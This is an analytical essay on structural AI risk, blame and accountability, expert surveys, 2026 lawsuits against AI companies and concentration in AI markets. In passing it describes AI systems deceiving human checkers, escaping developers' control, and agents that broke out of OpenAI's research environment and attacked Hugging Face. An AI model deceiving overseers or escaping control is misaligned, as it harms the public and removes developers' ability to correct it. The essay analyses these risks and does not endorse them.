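- **Misalignment.** The AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. It might give answers that human checkers find convincing, although it knows that they are wrong.
- **Mistakes.** The AI system causes harm directly, through a short series of outputs, without knowing that it will. A system running a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
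- **Structural risks.** Harm comes from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to just one of them would have prevented it.

Misalignment and mistakes together cover much of what people used to call accidents. A harm counts as misalignment if the reason for it is somewhere in the system or its training, and as a mistake if it isn't. If a system rejects loan applications because of a bias it has learned, that is misalignment, because "knowing" is used very broadly here and includes biases the system couldn't put into words. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user it hasn't been told is at a funeral, that is a mistake. The distinction matters to developers because they can look for a learned bias by examining the model, but examining it won't reveal where a user is.

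The paper says that its four areas are "not a categorization", since they overlap and may leave things out. For instance, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it escape from its developer's computers, which would combine misalignment with misuse. This caveat doesn't resolve a problem with the fourth area, which the paper defines in two ways.

The summary uses a version of the one-agent test, defining structural harms as those that nobody could have prevented simply by changing "one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls". The more detailed discussion in section 4.4 instead defines them as harms that no human or AI intends and that develop slowly enough, in principle, to leave plenty of time to counteract them. Only the second definition mentions speed, and it doesn't require more than one agent.

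The two can classify the same harm differently. Suppose twenty firms run trading programs that react to one another's sales, and the programs together wreck a market within ten minutes. Nobody intended it, and replacing any one program would have made little difference. This is a structural harm according to the summary, but not according to section 4.4, because there was no time to intervene. It doesn't fit well under mistakes either, since no single program's outputs would have caused the crash. Kilian cites a similar real event, the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes, partly because trading algorithms misread signals.

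One of the paper's own examples produces the opposite disagreement. Section 4.4 lists the danger that people's values could become fixed if everyone relied on the same AI assistant for morally important decisions. This might take decades, and perhaps nobody would intend it, so it meets that section's definition. But if everyone uses the same assistant, changing how it behaves might well prevent the harm, so the harm wouldn't be structural by the summary's test.

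The one-agent test is useful for identifying problems that a developer can't solve alone, and the emphasis on slowness is useful for identifying problems that develop slowly enough for a political response. These are different properties, so anyone whose plan depended on the label would have to specify which one they meant. The requirement that nobody intends the harm also matters for deliberate seizures of power, which a later section covers.

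After describing structural risks, the paper places them out of scope. Its summary gives three reasons: they form a much bigger category, each often needs its own approach, and an AI developer is badly placed to address them because they often call for new norms or institutions. Section 4.4 adds that people may need a wider political discussion just to decide what would count as a solution, and that no single technical fix is likely to solve most of the problems. According to the paper, some of its technical work should still help. For example, if developers learn to train models towards any chosen target, regulators could require them to meet standards that are hard to state precisely.

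None of these reasons implies that structural risks are small. The paper also leaves out mistakes, but on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm from them much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. It makes no such comparison for structural risks.

Google DeepMind's paper still takes a structural perspective, even though it treats structural risks as out of scope. When it discusses mistakes, it warns that military competition could lead people to deploy AI despite the dangers. Its opening pages say that developers need a broad consensus on standards to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Google DeepMind could exclude the problems classed as structural risks, but it still needed to consider incentives to explain why the remaining problems might be hard to control.

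### The claim that structure matters most

The 2019 article proposed only adding structure to what analysts already considered. Krueger and Kilian both go further, but they make different claims.

Krueger's claim, made in a short post of January 2023, is that the "large majority" of existential risk from AI is structural. The argument starts from motives. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish, and they will accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit. Without regulation, Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly and to ignore the costs that fall on others, as they would with any technology whose costs fall largely on outsiders. Even the disaster stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on out-of-control AI, involve races between developers and teams that talk themselves into cutting corners.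 (Krueger also objects to the word "accident", for reasons that have more to do with blame.)

If this is right, incentives play some part in most of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which I think is plausible. But it doesn't follow that most of the risk is structural rather than accidental. Krueger says explicitly that structural risk doesn't just mean risk without out-of-control AI, so the large majority can include cases in which an AI system escapes its makers' control. Someone who thinks most of the risk comes from AI systems with the wrong goals could agree with Krueger and still call those cases accidents. The researcher Steven Byrnes made a similar complaint in the comments, saying he couldn't tell how much of the dispute was about the connotations of a word and how much was about which disasters were likely.

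Krueger's reply to another comment is more modest than the post. Krueger wrote that even for people who think something closer to a pure accident is more likely, the structural story is plausible to more people and is sufficient cause for concern. This is a reason to talk about structure when persuading others, and it holds even if structure doesn't account for most of the risk.

The post compares AI with climate change, where reforming any single driver or power station achieves little. One difference is that a single reckless AI developer might be able to cause a catastrophe, while no single driver could ruin the climate. The comparison works best if developers are easily replaced, so that if one became more careful, another would soon take the same risks.

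Kilian claims that the interaction of technology with social systems poses a "more pressing and near-term challenge" to international security than accidents and bad actors do. This claim is narrower than Krueger's, because it covers only international security and a nearer problem is not necessarily a larger one. It is also hard to assess, because Kilian describes structural forces as foundational to the character and severity of accidents and misuse. If they are, they partly cause accidents and misuse, and a comparison would count some of the same harm on both sides.

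Kilian proposes measuring structural pressure with a "structural risk index", which would track how fast AI spreads, how far businesses and armies build it into their work, how well governments respond, and how dependent people become on it. Kilian says the index would measure forces and trends but would not quantify any particular risk. It could therefore indicate that the pressure was rising, but couldn't establish that structure causes more harm than anything else.

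### The expert surveys

With no measurement available, people have turned to expert opinion. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) came fairly close to the question in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers, some independent and the rest at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause.

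None of the five named scenarios was called structural. In one, a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, many AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence and eventually push humanity aside. In a third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, so humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future. The other two were a war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse outside such a war.

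The median answers for the five scenarios ranged from 10% to 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents disagreed a lot despite the similar medians for the five. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Respondents also weren't confident in their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die).

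Whether these answers support Krueger depends on which scenarios count as structural. Clarke and Whittlestone give the scenario about easily measured goals as an example of a risk with structural causes, and war plausibly counts too. The mean answers for the five scenarios were all between 15% and 18%, so those two together total between 30% and 36%. But a race between companies could also lead to the hostile system or the influence-seeking ones. If everything except misuse counts, the total is above 80%. Misuse can also have structural causes, as when researchers publish a model for the sake of their reputations, and if it is included the total is 100%.

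The survey's scenarios were meant to be separate. Its description of misuse, for example, excluded catastrophes in wars that would not have happened without AI. But one of its authors acknowledged in the comments that the scenarios might not be mutually exclusive. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since the researchers answered more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) reports another early survey, but it models possible futures rather than dividing a total risk into parts.

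A much more recent survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, whose 272 experts answered between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies carry on as they are, and again on the assumption that they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Four of the results bear on structure:

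| Risk | Carrying on as now | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competition tied for the highest average severity in the experts' ratings, but it has the lowest chance of catastrophe in this table. The differences in the table are small compared with the uncertainty, and the 95% interval for competition (12.0% to 21.6%) overlaps with all the others. When each expert picked three top concerns from the whole list, competition was not among the five most popular choices. These results suggest that experts think practical efforts would work well against competition, but not that they regard it as the greatest danger. The researchers warn, though, that risks with higher starting figures also had more room to fall.

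Overlap is a bigger problem here than in the earlier survey. If a company racing its rivals rushed out a system with dangerous capabilities and a million people died, an expert could reasonably count the deaths under competition, dangerous capabilities, or both. The researchers acknowledge that some of their risks overlap or interact and that their list "forced distinct labels" on them. They also did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen, so there is no total from which to calculate competition's share.

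The ratings also call for caution because the experts specialise in AI risk and have no established record as forecasters. Each expert rated the likelihood only of risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, and people who study a danger may be especially worried by it. A larger or better-calibrated panel would help with these problems but not with the overlap, which comes from listing a cause of disasters alongside the disasters it causes.

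A survey could avoid this by asking about changes instead of categories, such as how far the probability of one kind of catastrophe would fall if competition eased, if developers solved misalignment, or if nobody could get hold of dangerous models without permission. The 2025 panel partly did this by comparing two futures, but its "practical efforts" were deliberately vague, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies. Even with precise answers, the reductions might add up to more than 100%, as they did for the company with rushed releases and poor tests. But a government could still use them to see which change was likely to reduce the risk more.

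## Whether structural explanations excuse the people involved

A government can find out which change would reduce a risk most without deciding who is to blame for it, but people often treat the two questions as one. If a company says that competition forced it to release a dangerous system, a structural explanation of the danger can sound like agreement with the company. Krueger, by contrast, argues that the older term "accident" excuses developers and that structural language describes their conduct more honestly.

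### What people hear in "accident"

Krueger argues that calling a disaster caused by an AI system an accident absolves the people who developed or deployed it. They should have known better, and some of them almost certainly did. Krueger doesn't think they are excused by good intentions or by failing to predict exactly how the system would go wrong. "Misuse" doesn't fit either, because it suggests that the developers had nefarious purposes and got what they wanted. Krueger expects something between the two, in which fairly ordinary people talk themselves into a risk that they could see. Krueger later added to the post that the main objection was to treating the two words as a dichotomy.

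Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought instead that calling a product's failure an "accident" invites the question of why the maker hadn't dealt with the problem, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents, for example, and they blame Boeing for them. Shah agreed that in other settings "accident" conveys a lack of blame. Krueger called this a good point and conceded that there was a rhetorical case against the structural framing, but feared that people who dropped it would conclude that developers only needed to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives to be less careful.

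Shah was later the first author of the Google DeepMind paper, which defines "structural" partly by the absence of fault. The one-agent test can be met even when someone is at fault.

Other commenters on Krueger's post were divided too. John Wentworth associated "accident" with painfully obvious risks that nobody had mitigated, and thought engineers usually did the same. Olivier Coutu wrote that people in road safety are abandoning the word because it suggests that nobody should be blamed. Steven Byrnes replied that President Carter's commission on the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Rob Bensinger doubted that a harsher term would help, because researchers who don't feel reckless at work may decide that "recklessness risk" doesn't concern them. All of them relied on examples and their own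 sense of the words, so the exchange doesn't establish how most people understand them.

Byrnes also defended the distinction behind the words, which is whether the people who switched on an AI system would have wanted it to kill everyone. He had found that newcomers assume they would, even after many explanations, because the alternative sounds like science fiction. He therefore wanted a single word for all the bad outcomes that follow when an AI system does things its designers never wanted, however negligent the designers were. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident. Bensinger also defended the distinction, and Krueger asked him whether "intend" meant that people sought the outcome or merely that they could have predicted it.

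Even so, Byrnes agreed that accident and misuse are a bad dichotomy for catastrophes from very powerful AI, and gave a case that fits neither. Two countries go to war, and the generals on each side want their AI system to win even if it kills bystanders. Both systems do what the generals want, and together they kill everyone. Neither system defied its designers, so Byrnes wouldn't call this an accident, but he didn't necessarily want to call either side a bad actor. The case is also awkward for the one-agent test because the deaths come from an interaction, which seems structural, yet either government might have prevented most of them by switching off its own system and losing the war.

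### A ladder of fault

Krueger's post includes a slide on legal notions of culpability, adapted from one by Henry Ashton. Criminal law has more than two categories because defendants can cause the same harm with different states of mind. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, has four grades of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Below these are harms for which nobody is at fault.

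Suppose a company releases a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and criminals use it to shut down a group of hospitals. The company's place on the ladder depends on what its managers wanted and knew:

- **Intent.** The managers release the model in order to bring down the hospitals, which belong to a business rival.
- **Known side effect.** They only want the revenue, but their tests leave practically no doubt that criminals will use the model in this way.
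- **Recklessness.** Their testers put the chance of such an attack at 10%. The managers read the report and release the model on schedule, because a competitor is about to launch a similar one.
- **Negligence.** Nobody at the company tests for the danger, although any careful developer would have done so.
- **Pure accident.** The company tests thoroughly and finds nothing, and the criminals succeed by a method that no reasonable tester would have looked for.

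If "accident" means any harm the makers didn't intend, it covers all but the first of these. Someone told that the hospitals went down by accident can't tell whether the managers were unlucky or had read a report predicting it. Seb Farquhar, another commenter, understood Krueger to mean that most of the danger may come from negligent but unintended events, which Farquhar placed between accident and misuse.

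The ladder grades one party's conduct, whereas "accident" and "misuse" are supposed to classify a whole event. The criminals intended the harm in every version of the story, so the attack is always misuse by them, regardless of how much the company is to blame.

Under the Model Penal Code, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A competitor's launch date doesn't change what the managers knew, so it can't turn recklessness into negligence. To use competition as an excuse, they would have to argue that it justified a one-in-ten chance of closing hospitals, and a week's lead in the market hardly seems enough. A government that rushed out a defensive system while under attack from another country might have a better case.

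### The problem of many hands

In a company, one engineer may know about a flaw, a manager may know only the launch date, and a director may have written the policy that let the manager ignore the engineer. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that it is hard to hold any official morally responsible for a modern state's decisions because so many officials contribute to them.

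Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, extended the argument to large organisations in general. Blaming individuals for the whole result may punish people who could not have prevented it, while blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, however much or little each of them did. Thompson still thinks we can pursue individual responsibility much further than people usually do. On the standard view, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He then examines the excuses that officials commonly give. A company that says it has to race because others do could use several of them too.

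One excuse is that somebody else would have done it anyway. Suppose two companies are about to release models with the same flaw, and criminals need only one of the models to attack hospitals. The chance of an attack is 10% if either company or both go ahead, and zero if neither does. If both go ahead, each can truthfully say that its release made no difference, and by the one-agent test the risk is structural. But if this excuses one company, it excuses the other too, and nobody is responsible for a risk they created together. Thompson therefore adopts a rule from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, under which an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. Both releases meet that standard, so each company can be responsible even when the risk is structural.

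Officials also say that they had no choice. Thompson thinks they usually mean that they didn't choose their options. He compares them to the sea captain in Aristotle who must either throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still makes a choice, and how we judge it depends on what alternatives he realistically had. Thompson allows that American regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted on more spending on safety. Similarly, a company that can't realistically delay a model's release for a year may be able to delay it for a month, or offer the model only to customers it has vetted.

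A structural explanation most weakens the excuse of ignorance. An executive may not have known that a particular team skipped a test. For Thompson, that ignorance is no excuse, because the executive should have expected such mistakes when strong incentives to finish quickly made them likely. Executives who blame the race for the skipped test admit that they knew about the pressure, which gave them a reason to check.

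Thompson accepts that something may be left over once we have given everyone their share of blame for an oil spill or a financial crisis, since the harm can still seem out of all proportion to anything those people did. Philip Pettit has gone further and argued that an organisation can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply to both that people are too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in such cases, mainly because of how they look for it.

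Thompson proposes giving named people the job of finding and correcting faults in an organisation's design, so that everyone will know whom to blame if they fail. These overseers have to be both independent and well informed, but the two requirements conflict because the people who know an organisation best tend to have friends there. An AI company could appoint such overseers, and they might stop managers from ignoring test reports. But they could do little about the company's competitors, so overseeing the whole industry would require somebody with authority over all the companies.

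### Whether power needs an agent

In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, a tenant farmer wants to know whom to shoot for evicting him. The man on the tractor takes orders from the bank, the bank takes orders from somewhere in the East, and perhaps there is nobody to shoot. The political theorists Hayward and Lukes (2012) echo this scene in the title of their dialogue, *Nobody to Shoot?* They disagree about whether to speak of power when some people are clearly constrained but nobody in particular seems responsible.

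Steven Lukes holds that power belongs to agents, meaning people or organisations we can hold responsible for limiting others' freedom. Agents can exercise power without intending those limits, and can do so by failing to act. In older American cities, for example, poor and black residents struggled to find decent homes. On this view, a landlord who turned black tenants away had power over them, and so did an official who could have improved matters and didn't. But part of the problem arose because large numbers of white middle-class families moved to the suburbs, each for its own reasons, and eroded the tax base of the cities they left. Lukes would call that part structural, not an effect of power.

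Clarissa Hayward thinks this leaves out too much. Public and private money encouraged the move to the suburbs, and local governments could spend their taxes on services only for their own residents. People made these arrangements and could change them, but someone who looks only for culprits will overlook them. The culprits are also under pressure. A suburban official who bans apartment buildings answers to the voters already living there and has to compete with neighbouring towns for businesses and wealthy residents.

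Hayward relies here on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who asked in a 2004 article on global labour justice who was responsible for conditions in sweatshops. Factory owners are liable for what they do to their workers, but shoppers, brands and governments also keep the trade going, and nobody can trace exactly how much each contributes. Young argued that all of them share a political responsibility, which is forward-looking and doesn't imply guilt. They must work with others to change the process that produces the harm, and the more powerful can be expected to do more. Young meant this to supplement ordinary liability, so an owner who locks the fire exits is still guilty of doing so.

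Lukes accepts that there is political as well as moral responsibility, and says that officials who could help to remedy a problem are responsible for doing so even if they had no part in causing it. He keeps the word "power" for agents partly because he distrusts powerful people who escape their responsibilities by "blaming the system". His example is Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Donald Rumsfeld, then the defence secretary, said that under the Constitution state and local officials respond first. Lukes suggests that those in strategic positions had an overwhelming responsibility to bypass the formal rules as the water rose.

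Lukes would ask a company that says it must race whether it could have acted otherwise. If competition left it no option, it was powerless and only passed the pressure on. A start-up with three months of funding left could perhaps make that claim, but it is much less convincing from one of the largest developers, which can raise money and get a hearing from ministers. Lukes also considers what agents could do together, so several companies that can't stop separately may have the power to stop jointly. He admits that judging when an agent could have acted otherwise is highly contentious.

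Hayward could accept that verdict on the company and still object that the race would continue. Under Young's account, investors, engineers, customers and officials would all share the task of changing it, but each could wait for the others to act. Thompson comments that if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it, so he wants specific people named as overseers. In *Re-structuring Power*, Bates (2010) criticizes both Lukes and Hayward for not fully showing how power exists in structure and agency at once.

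### Sorting risks by who is accountable

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell put accountability at the centre of their classification of AI risks, *TASRA*. They ask whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. The method comes from fault trees, diagrams with which safety engineers work through every combination of conditions so that no possible failure is left out. Their six types are:

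1. **Diffusion of responsibility.** No single institution is primarily responsible for creating the technology.
2. **Bigger than expected.** The technology affects society on a much larger scale than its makers foresaw.
3. **Worse than expected.** The makers want a large effect and think it will be good, but it turns out to be harmful.
4. **Wilful indifference.** The makers are unconcerned about the moral consequences.
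5. **Criminal weaponisation.** Criminals turn the technology to harmful ends.
6. **State weaponisation.** Governments do so.

All but the first roughly match the legal levels of culpability. Effects that are bigger or worse than expected would usually count as negligence or pure accident. Wilful indifference covers recklessness and known side effects, and the two kinds of weaponisation involve intent.

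Critch and Russell illustrate wilful indifference with an imaginary company, X-corp, whose automated testing system learns to attract users by making them cause problems for one another that only X-corp's products can solve. Some employees complain, but the company never finds a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. One of them arranges an outside audit, but the auditors find no fault because nobody can work out what the system is doing.

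In one story about diffused responsibility, employers screen applicants with a free program that predicts whether someone will be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, so more of them steal to meet their basic needs. The police use the same program to choose whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests make its predictions about these people still worse. No employer or police force created the cycle, though an employer who knew the predictions were unfair would still be at fault for relying on them.

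Under Critch and Russell's scheme, a company that races its competitors could fall under wilful indifference or diffusion of responsibility. If it released a dangerous model after its own testers had warned it, that would be wilful indifference, whatever its competitors were doing. But Critch and Russell also imagine an economy in which automated companies outcompete those that keep human workers and supply one another, until people can no longer safely shut them down. Competition drives this process, which they classify as diffusion of responsibility. The scheme thus distinguishes one company's product from the combined effect of many companies, and it doesn't accept competition as an excuse for a company that knowingly releases a dangerous product.

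They also still look for somebody to hold accountable when responsibility is diffuse. They note that harm can result because nobody is responsible, and they propose creating that responsibility. Regulators would classify and test algorithms much as the American government does food and drugs, and one or more institutions would monitor how AI systems interact around the world. This is close to Thompson's remedy, applied to a much larger organisation.

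### Drifting toward failure

People under competitive pressure still know about a danger, but organisations can also lose sight of one. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI companies an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but the organisation took each safe return as further evidence that the damage was acceptable. Eventually those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe, whereas previously someone had to show that it was safe.

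Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind such drift:

- pressure to produce results;
- false assurance from past success;
- divisions within an organisation that keep safety information from those who need it;
- overseers who grow too close to the people they oversee.

They find all four in AI development. For example, companies write and enforce the safety policies that are supposed to constrain them, and they treat the uneventful release of one model as grounds for releasing the next. None of this requires bad intentions. The managers who approved the *Challenger* launch believed it was safe.

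Managers who don't realise that they are taking a serious risk can't be consciously disregarding it, so they are at most negligent. Drift may therefore be a better excuse than competition. Barkett and colleagues describe it as failure without negligence or malice, but that goes too far if "negligence" has its legal meaning, because a careful person might have noticed what the managers missed. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the seals could fail in the cold, and others overruled them. AI companies also know this history. Barkett and colleagues grant that the AI field is much more aware of its risks than NASA was, and by Thompson's standard that awareness makes it harder to plead ignorance.

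Whether AI companies are drifting is less certain. Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their safety policies, but both could also happen in organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether successive policy revisions follow competitors' moves or new information about safety, but leave that study to future work.

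Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw similar lessons from disasters including Chernobyl and *Challenger*. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs.) They argue that people had known about the hazards but failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons, so these were not freak events. They are particularly concerned that organisations shift blame to operators who had little real control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, and Kroll and colleagues see Uber's backup driver as one. A structural explanation partly excuses the driver because it points to decisions that Uber made, so it doesn't excuse Uber in the same way.

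Kroll and colleagues favour investigations that try to improve the system instead of treating individual blame as the main remedy, provided the organisation has made clear who decides what. Thompson is warier, pointing to the commission on the September 11 attacks, which declined to assign individual blame. One of its chairmen later said a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson understands that choice but thinks it made the report a poorer guide for later officials. American transport safety partly solves the problem by having the NTSB look for causes while courts decide on liability, and federal law keeps the board's reports out of civil suits for damages. Barkett and colleagues suggest a similar investigator for AI.

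### The 2026 lawsuits

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Some people described the agents as "rogue", which makes the attack sound like an accident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

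The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Ignoring such signs is reckless, while missing them is only negligent, and it may take records inside the company to establish which happened. OpenAI has told the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state accuses it of refusing to provide detailed information about all its incidents. The state traces the attack to an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, which is in a sense a structural explanation, though the state offers it as an accusation.

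In June 2026, Florida announced a suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harm to ChatGPT users (Fortune, 2026). The state's Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct".

Four nonprofit groups have made a broader attempt to hold companies responsible. On November 12, 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Their suit alleges, under California's unfair competition law, that the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems. The groups also object that no other industry is allowed to treat its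 development of unsafe products "as inevitable".

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) devotes much of its opening to statements by the companies' own leaders. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. These remarks make it hard for either to plead ignorance. But they are predictions about AI in general, which are weaker evidence of recklessness than a test report on a particular model would be. The plaintiffs also point to recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, which connect the general warnings to something the companies did.

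The groups are asking for a court order, not damages, so the suit is mostly about what the companies do next. Suing all five together also partly answers the excuse that somebody else would have gone ahead, because if a court stopped all of them, none would fall behind the other four. The companies could still make the same excuse on behalf of their country by pointing to developers in China, whom a Californian judge can't bind.

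The companies do have some evidence that their options are limited. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to slow down together, claiming that the agreement broke competition law and made their subscriptions less valuable, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The same four companies also face a suit for continuing to develop new models. But the antitrust plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes. A company that says it can't stop alone could still ask for rules that would bind its competitors too.

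## Where dominance by firms fits

The lawsuits over slowing down, and over failing to slow down, all concern companies that still have serious rivals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote very little about what happens if one company gets far ahead of the rest. They raise two relevant points without developing them. They mention monopolistic markets in a single clause, as a possible outcome "if AI leads to increasing returns to scale and thereby favors big companies", and one of their questions about new technology is whether it makes competition look winner-take-all.

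Dafoe's 2020 essay goes a little further by listing winner-take-all markets, alongside the oligopolies already mentioned, among the processes that could make the world more unequal and less democratic. The essay doesn't explain why AI would favour big companies, which economists have done more to explain.

### Why size can lower costs

A company has increasing returns to scale when its average cost falls as it serves more customers. Suppose an AI model costs $1 billion to develop and another $20 per user to run. For a company with 100 million users, development comes to $10 per user, so the average cost is $30. For one with 10 million users, development comes to $100 per user, so the average cost is $120. The larger company could charge $40 and make a profit of $1 billion, while the smaller one would lose $80 per user at that price, even if its engineers were just as good.

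Costs like these limit how many companies a market can support. At a price of $40, each user contributes $20 towards development, so a company needs 50 million users to break even, and a market of 200 million users has room for four companies. If the next model costs $4 billion to develop and nothing else changes, the market has room for only one. But if the new model is so much better that people will pay $100 for it, each user contributes $80, and the market has room for four again.

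Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, were unsure whether the cost of leading models or the expected profits would grow faster. Spending on computing power for these models had roughly tripled every year. They thought this was increasingly pushing the market towards natural monopoly, in which one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. A single model can also check code, edit prose and plan holidays, so a company that has paid for it once can enter many markets cheaply.

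Newcomers also need computing power, data and skilled staff. Companies that own search engines or video sites have data that others can't get, and much of the public web is being closed to data collection. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Such blocking hurts newcomers more than companies that have already copied the articles. Researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of computing power, so a new company usually has to pay extra to hire them away from the leading companies.

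Other forces that push towards dominance are weaker for AI companies than they were for social networks. A social network is of little use to people whose friends aren't on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when a friend joins. Users' conversations supply some training data, though they aren't the main reason models improve. The economist Joshua Gans has shown that such data can even favour the company that is behind, if each extra batch is worth sufficiently less than the one before.

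AI may also widen a lab's lead by speeding up AI research. Suppose the leading lab's models make its research 50% faster, and its nearest rival's models make its research 25% faster. After a year, the leader has done what would have taken 18 months without AI, and the rival what would have taken 15, so the gap has grown by three months. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, and think it could eventually produce a large monopoly. The effect would weaken if further progress became much harder, or if the rival could use the leader's best model.

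Access to the best models matters for competition, even when a company restricts it for other reasons. Anthropic released its Mythos models only to selected companies because of cybersecurity concerns. The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* gives this as an example of how early partnerships can confer an undue advantage.

### How concentrated the markets are

Concentration is clearest in the physical equipment. The OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) collected these estimates of worldwide shares:

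| Product or service | Leading suppliers | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for printing advanced chips | ASML | over 80% |
| Manufacture of advanced AI chips | TSMC | over 80% |
| Graphics processors for AI | Nvidia | over 80% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | over 60% together |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | over 60% together |
| Chip-design software | Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens | over 60% together |

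Some of the underlying studies are several years old, and the OECD did not define the markets as a competition authority would. But more recent evidence doesn't suggest that the equipment markets have become much more competitive. *Competition in GenAI*, the think tank cep's update of its earlier assessment, found that Nvidia had become more dominant despite Google's own chips and the arrival of new cloud companies.

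The largest companies are also spreading into one another's businesses. In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) divided the industry into five layers: computing hardware, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. The American giants they studied sold products in two of these layers on average in the early 2000s. They now sell in three or four, and recently accounted for nearly 70% of AI producers' deals for models. As CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025) explains, a big cloud company may rent computing power to an AI developer, invest in that developer and help sell its models, while also having a competing model of its own.

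Competition is much stronger among the models themselves. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI had most of the market and its GPT-4 had a clear technological lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had produced a better model than the original GPT-4. The OECD brief counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of developers offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually keeps that position for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The cep researchers say competition between models was notably stronger than they had expected.

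Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are part of the reason. The best are Chinese and some months behind the leading proprietary models. In the cost example, a newcomer using such a model avoids most of the $1 billion and can serve people for little more than $20 each. The leader can then charge extra only for being a few months ahead. That extra charge could still be large if a few months' lead came to matter more, as it would if AI greatly accelerated research.

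The count of developers doesn't show how many customers each one has. The OECD says market shares are hard to obtain, but it still calls the market highly oligopolistic. The price index tracks the cost per unit of text, but AI agents use far more text per task than a chatbot does, so the bill for a task may rise while the index falls.

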